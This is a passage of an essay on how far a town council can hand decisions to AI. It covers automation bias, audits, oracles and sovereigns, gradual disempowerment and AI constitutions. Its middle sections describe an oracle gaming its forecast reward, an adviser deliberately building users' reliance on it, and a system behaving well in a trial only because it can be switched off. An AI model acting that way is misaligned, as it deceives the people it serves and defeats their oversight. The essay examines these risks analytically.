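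The most direct protection is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of interrupting quick agreement with an AI, including asking people to decide first. Overall, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an office that chose software based on staff satisfaction would probably remove them.

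Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can also make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer beforehand agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer didn't lengthen the task in this study, but it would in an office where people now read only the recommendation and not the file.

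If a full check of a water application takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 of them without seeing the system's recommendations would take 250 hours. The town could check a random tenth this way, which would take 25 hours and still show how often the officer's own judgment matched the system's recommendation. For the weekly quota, each councillor could write down a figure before seeing the one the forecast recommends.

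A system can also give several options instead of one recommendation. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that the system present the evidence for and against each option and leave the ranking to people. Little evidence exists on whether this works for councils. The Kentucky findings support it indirectly. Adding a recommendation to a score changed judges' decisions in close cases, so leaving it out should reduce the machine's influence.

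A list of options can also mislead, because a system can place the plan it ranks highest between two that nobody would choose. The council can guard against this by setting the criteria itself. It could ask for the plan that best protects the gardens, the one that best protects the laundry, and the one that leaves households the most water. Councillors would then need time to compare three plans, and they would not get a single clear recommendation when one plan is better.

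Many offices ask staff for reasons only when they depart from the machine's advice, as Polish job centres did, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring reasons for following the advice as well would mean that staff had to justify either choice. The nearest evidence comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a laboratory experiment that didn't test written reasons but in which people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy.

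Writing reasons for 1,000 decisions would take 50 hours at three minutes each. Officers under pressure would soon copy a standard sentence or have a language model write one. A supervisor could read a sample and send back any reason that would fit every file. For minor cases, the town would do better to drop the requirement to give reasons than to collect insincere ones.

These procedures work only if officers have enough time to review each case. An officer who signs 300 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds per decision. If a real check takes 15 minutes, she can complete 30 a day, so the town needs ten officers or has to admit that the machine decides most cases. The town might sensibly let the system grant the easy requests and send only the proposed refusals to a person.

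US federal rules provide a precedent for a caseload limit by barring laboratory staff who screen cervical smears from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Regulators count a slide as half if the screener views only the parts a machine selects, so a screener can examine up to 200 of these. A council that set a caseload limit would also face pressure to raise it each time its system improved.

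### Procedures that reveal drift

An office can publish how often its staff override the system. The rate is cheap to collect, and a fall from 8% to 1% in a year could prompt questions. Direct evidence that publishing it keeps staff from gradually deferring to the system is hard to find. The rate can't show whether overrides are right, so the town shouldn't set a target for it. The town should also publish the results of a second, independent check on a sample of both followed and overridden decisions, though this check is more expensive.

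Planting errors in a machine's advice gives a better measure of whether people are still checking it. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, partly because people miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People checking a very accurate AI adviser face the same problem because its errors are rare.

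In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 participants to run a simulated industrial process and exposed some of them to failures of a decision aid. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although the training didn't completely remove the risk of relying on it too much.

The drought town could add 40 invented applications with wrong decisions to every 1,000 real ones, which would increase the officer's work by 4%. If she caught 30 of them, her true detection rate would probably be between 60% and 86%. The invented cases must look real, and the software must remove them before they affect anyone's water. They can include only kinds of error someone has thought of. Too many could lead the officer to distrust a system that is usually right.

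Testing a council this way is harder because councillors might publicly defend a plan that turns out to be fake. An auditor could instead run an announced, private exercise in which councillors review three draft plans, one of which contains a serious mistake.

An expiry date ends the system's role unless the council votes to renew it. Similar rules for government agencies have had mixed results. In *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990), Kearney reported that 36 American states had adopted laws that would close agencies unless lawmakers renewed them, and that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended the laws. Reviewing the agencies took a lot of time, and renewal can become routine for legislators, just as approving a quota can for councillors.

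To keep renewal a real choice, the council could have its staff set the quota by hand for one week every three months, without seeing the system's figure until they finish. This would take several days of work each time and might produce a slightly worse quota, but the staff would keep their skills, and councillors would have a recent comparison before voting on renewal.

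## Would the answer change if AI became far more capable than people?

The procedures that keep a system advisory depend on people who can check at least some of its work. The drought town's staff can set a quota by hand for a week and compare it with the system's figure. If AI became far better than people at every kind of thinking, that comparison would mostly reveal the staff's mistakes. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe such "superintelligent" AI as speculative but say it would transform politics. It might strengthen the case for letting AI decide, but it would also make that choice much harder to undo if it went badly.

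### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts very capable AI systems by what people let them do. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary from an online reading group, gives his definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range.

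| Kind of AI | In the drought town | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The council asks how to make the water last 150 days and receives a plan | Advisory |
| Genie | The council orders the system to make the water last, and it works the valves until the rain comes | Enforcing, and partly deciding |
| Sovereign | The system looks after the town's water permanently and sets its own quotas | Deciding and enforcing |

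Bostrom thinks there is little difference between genies and sovereigns. For example, if the town council tells a genie to "make the water last," the genie has to decide whether to close the laundry, which is a political choice. It also has to follow the council's intention rather than its exact words, since shutting every valve would also make the water last.

Each kind of system could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle could write out instructions for every valve, and if staff followed them, it would control the water as much as a genie does. Bostrom distinguishes the three by how they keep a powerful system under control, not by what the system could ultimately do.

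### Is an oracle safe?

An oracle seems the safest of the three because nothing happens until someone acts on its answers. But people can still misuse an oracle that works perfectly. A mayor could ask it how to win every future election. Bostrom also points out that anyone who can build a good oracle can probably build an AI that acts.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists other dangers, raised by Bostrom, that could come from the oracle itself. An oracle might lead its users to ask easier questions, or change the world so that its answers are easier to get right. If engineers reward an AI for accurate forecasts of water use, it could improve its score by recommending strict rationing, because rationed use is easier to predict.

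The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom *Superintelligence 15* quotes, disagrees with the view that an oracle has no goals and would never do such things. He thinks a system has to choose what to learn, what to ignore and which of countless possible replies to give. People don't notice these choices when they tell someone the time, so they imagine that answering questions needs no goals.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how a system could gain control through advice alone. A person follows the advice in a fraction ε of their choices and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each round, the fraction becomes

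(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η measures how much the adviser's messages build reliance and δ measures how fast reliance fades. Suppose the town's water officer starts by following the system in 10% of her choices, and that η is 0.06 a week and δ is 0.02. She will follow it in 47% of her choices after ten weeks and 68% after six months, and the figure will level off at 75%. If the messages built reliance only a sixth as fast, it would level off at 33%.

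An adviser that is rewarded for the user's approval can gain by making the user rely on it, but only if the relationship lasts long enough for the gain to outweigh the effort. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best strategy never includes building reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen. A council that tested its system in short sessions could therefore miss what the system would do over a year. Wiping the system's memory often enough removes the incentive, and limiting how far people follow the advice reduces the possible loss, but neither reverses decisions the adviser has already influenced.

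Oberman describes the equation for reliance as a deliberate caricature. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own, as a good council would. That ability protects people, but the protection weakens as the gap in understanding between people and AI grows, because a council that can't follow the reasoning behind a plan can do little to improve it.

### Will tools turn into agents?

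Even if oracles were safe, people might not be content with them. Gwern argues that tools, his term for AI systems that only supply information, will lose out to agents, which act on their own.

His first reason is economic. If a machine works out an answer in one minute and a person takes nine minutes to check it, making the machine instant would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, while dropping the check would cut it to one. As the machine improves, the check takes up a larger share of the total time. The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people played with the help of computers, the human players at first chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

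The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that only processes what people give it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI built only to advise may recommend that it be allowed to act. If a council asks for the best plan within its resources, those resources include the AI, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge.

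Part of this prediction has come true. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them, and the UAE plans to have agents deliver half of its government services. But the argument from competition applies to some bodies more than others. A trading firm that waits for human approval loses money to faster firms, while a town council can allocate water more slowly than its neighbour and still survive. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Lawmakers sometimes keep a person in control even when a stricter machine would probably save more lives, as with Europe's rule that drivers can override speed assistance.

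### What a more powerful system could offer

The best case for giving a superhuman AI a binding role is that people handle some problems badly no matter how good the advice they get. Some dangers might leave no time for a vote. Suppose an attacker's AI breaks into the town's pumps and changes its method every second. The council can't approve each countermeasure, so the town will lose its water unless a system responds on its own. But as with the burst water main, the council can authorise the response in advance and limit what the system may shut off and for how long.

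In a conflict between countries, much of the pressure to act quickly comes from the machines on both sides. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, even if it distrusts those people. The paper argues that sufficient human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. If every country kept an agreement to leave people in control, none would need to react within milliseconds, but each would have to trust the others to comply.

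A very capable AI might make such agreements possible. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) draws on a finding from the study of war. A party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so its weaker rival may prefer to fight early. Suppose the drought town shares a river with a town upstream that is building a dam. The two agree to take half the water each, but in five years the upstream town will be able to take all of it, so the drought town has a reason to sabotage the dam now. That reason would disappear if an AI that neither town could alter ran the sluice gates. A human judge could order the gates open, but might not be able to make the stronger town obey.

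Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is the most ambitious. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, and would act where those wishes agree. A resident who opposes the pipeline because he misread a chart would get the result he would have chosen had he read it correctly. In a comment on *Superintelligence 15*, one reader explains that the aim is to consider everyone, so that no individual's present values dominate. The same reader thinks the proposal could work even if the AI's creators were mistaken about human values. It would also partly answer Estlund's question of what makes the expert boss, because the AI would claim to carry out the people's own wishes.

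### Whose wishes would count?

Before the AI could begin, someone would have to decide whom it should consult. The town might include only its voters, or also its children, the people downstream and those not yet born. People already disagree about this, and an AI can't settle it by consulting everyone's improved wishes, because the disagreement is about who counts as "everyone".

More knowledge may not produce agreement. A market gardener and a laundry owner who both knew everything about the town's water could still want different things. The AI would then either have no shared wish to act on or have to weigh their wishes by a rule somebody had chosen.

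Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem* goes further and argues that governing shapes people's preferences as well as counting them. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* objects that even if an AI could identify people's judgements, nothing would ensure that those judgements came from informed debate among free and equal citizens. Even if the AI simulated that debate, as a defender of Yudkowsky's proposal might suggest, the residents wouldn't have taken part in it. If one of them rejected the outcome, the AI could tell her that a better-informed version of herself agrees with it, and she couldn't contest that.

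### Could anyone check its aims or correct it?

The people who hand over power also need to know what the system is trying to achieve. Mohseni cites several studies in which AI systems acted as if they had goals their developers didn't intend. Bostrom suggests that a genie or a sovereign could describe its actions before taking them. *Superintelligence 15* points out that this works only if the system roughly knows what might upset people. Any description of a large and complicated future leaves out nearly everything, and a system that misunderstands people's values will leave out things that matter to them.

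A long trial doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can still switch the system off during it. A system that behaves well only for that reason would pass the trial, and people couldn't switch it off after the handover.

Permanent power also makes a low error rate less valuable, because mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the council makes one major decision a year, gets one in 20 badly wrong, and takes two years to correct each mistake. On average, 0.1 bad decisions are in force at any time. A sovereign that makes decisions at the same rate and gets only one in 100 badly wrong, but never corrects a mistake, has an average of 0.1 bad decisions in force after ten years and 0.5 after fifty.

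A country could become locked into the first AI it puts in charge, even if that AI was not a good choice. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that societies often become locked into a technology because of sunk costs, routines or small chance events, and less often because it was the best available.

The two towns could reduce the danger by agreeing that the rules for the sluice gates can change only if both consent. Neither could then cheat alone, and together they could fix an error that hurt them both. But if the error gave the upstream town more than its share, that town could refuse to fix it. Making a system harder to change therefore helps it enforce a promise but also makes its mistakes last longer.

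### Losing control without handing it over

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without ever appointing an AI as sovereign, even if AI improved without sudden jumps and every system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people. States need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and any of these people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. If AI took over the work, both kinds of control would weaken.

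A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has been compared to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. When a government doesn't need taxes from its people, they take less part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. The same could happen in a state funded by AI companies. It could also replace police and soldiers with machines, which would remove the risk of police and soldiers refusing an order or joining a revolt.

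Elections could continue and politicians would still pass laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Things could appear to go well, with less crime and better services. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people may be richer than before but have less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even basic necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

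Suppose robots come to run the market gardens in the drought town, and the gardens then pay most of the town's taxes. In the next drought, the council has a financial reason to protect the gardens' water before the households'. The gardens' former workers can still vote, but they can no longer strike.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can shift the burden to the second. If the state taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, for example, people would have money but would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

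Mohseni models part of this argument mathematically. In his model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before AI. Suppose also that the AI doesn't care about people and they can't hurt it. If the AI could produce 60% as much without people, it would give up any share of the resources under 40% to keep them working, so a deal that leaves people better off is possible. If it could produce 90% as much without people, it would give up less than 10%, and no such deal exists. People would then do as well as before only if the AI cared about them enough. If the AI's goals were insatiable, its care for people would have to become almost perfect as its capability grew.

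### How convincing is gradual disempowerment?

The most obvious objection is that people will still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the remedies for this kind of disempowerment are political, since humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Most democracies pay pensioners generously although few of them work or fight, which is some evidence that voting can protect people the state doesn't need. But pensioners have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire one day, so this doesn't show how a state would treat a whole population it didn't need. Oil states also vary in how democratic they are. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a state's need for its people's taxes.

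Jedlička thinks the theory treats people as passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but he thinks they leave out the reactions that would slow the process. He expects people to resist, as they did when machinery provoked riots in nineteenth-century England and when film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

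This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or worldwide, but a weaker reason to think that people would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which no employer does. If they are right, resistance would work best early, before most people had felt much harm.

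Mohseni reports Matthew Barnett's more hopeful argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Barnett may be right, but people can be safe and comfortable and still have no say in how they are governed.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get around costlier limits, and countries that accept them may fall behind those that don't.

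### A habit of deference

In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, a 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Sorota traces the danger to citizens' habits. He argues that representative democracies already run on a "paradigm of deference", in which people vote every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts. In his view, AI fits easily into this arrangement, and its recommendation becomes the default and later the rule.

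Sorota recalls a 1950 story by Isaac Asimov in which four supercomputers keep the world peaceful and prosperous. They deliberately ruin the plans of a few people who want to weaken them, and those people never learn why their plans failed. Sorota writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", and so would object even if the supercomputers had fully explained what they did.

He warns that as AI becomes more capable, people who let machines decide small things will struggle to take back control when the stakes are highest. He compares them to Soviet citizens, who had little experience of political debate when Mikhail Gorbachev opened it up in the 1980s. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Soviet state punished independent politics, whereas someone who lets an app plan a journey can still go to a council meeting. Letting machines decide small matters might even free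 time for large ones.

Sorota wants governments to use AI to widen public debate. Taiwan's vTaiwan platform uses machine learning to sort thousands of comments on a proposal and show where people agree, without recommending a policy. In Deschutes County, Oregon, an AI recorded and summarised a citizens' assembly on youth homelessness so outsiders could follow its discussions. A much more capable system could do this work too, and people would keep practising the judgement they need to supervise it.

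### Who should write the system's principles?

If people come to rely on very capable systems, the principles developers train them to follow will matter as much as many laws. Private companies now write most of these principles. Jedlička notes that Elon Musk and his company xAI have publicly described their chatbot, Grok, as "anti-woke". A company that takes such a stance can influence political conversations with millions of people who never voted for it.

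Anthropic's written constitution for Claude is a more open approach. Abiri (2024) describes an early version in *Public Constitutional AI*. Anthropic had the model reconsider responses that were "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", then rewarded answers that followed the principles during training. Abiri thinks this method gives the public something to read and debate but does little to explain any particular answer.

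His main criticism is that a company that chooses the principles is asking everyone else to trust it with political choices. Good principles wouldn't remove this objection, because authority in a democracy comes partly from a community's own debates and shared experience. Abiri proposes that the public write the constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require developers to use it in training every frontier model in the country, or give them strong incentives to do so. This would cover private systems as well as the government's.

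Abiri's proposal would give the principles a better claim to authority, but a government that controlled the drafting could make every model in the country give answers that favor it. Jedlička cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in line with China's binding rules on content. With competing private constitutions, citizens can at least compare answers. A public constitution would therefore need protection from the government of the day, as an ordinary constitution does.

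The drought town could start by setting rules for its own system. Residents could decide whether it may argue for one side in a referendum, and whether it should help people work through a question before giving them its answer. They could also decide what it must do if a mayor cancels an election and orders it to shut off his opponents' water. Human staff might refuse such an order, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that this check will disappear when machines replace the staff. Requiring the system to refuse would restore some of that check. It would also let a machine disobey an official, so residents would have to settle in advance which orders it should refuse and who could overrule a mistaken refusal.
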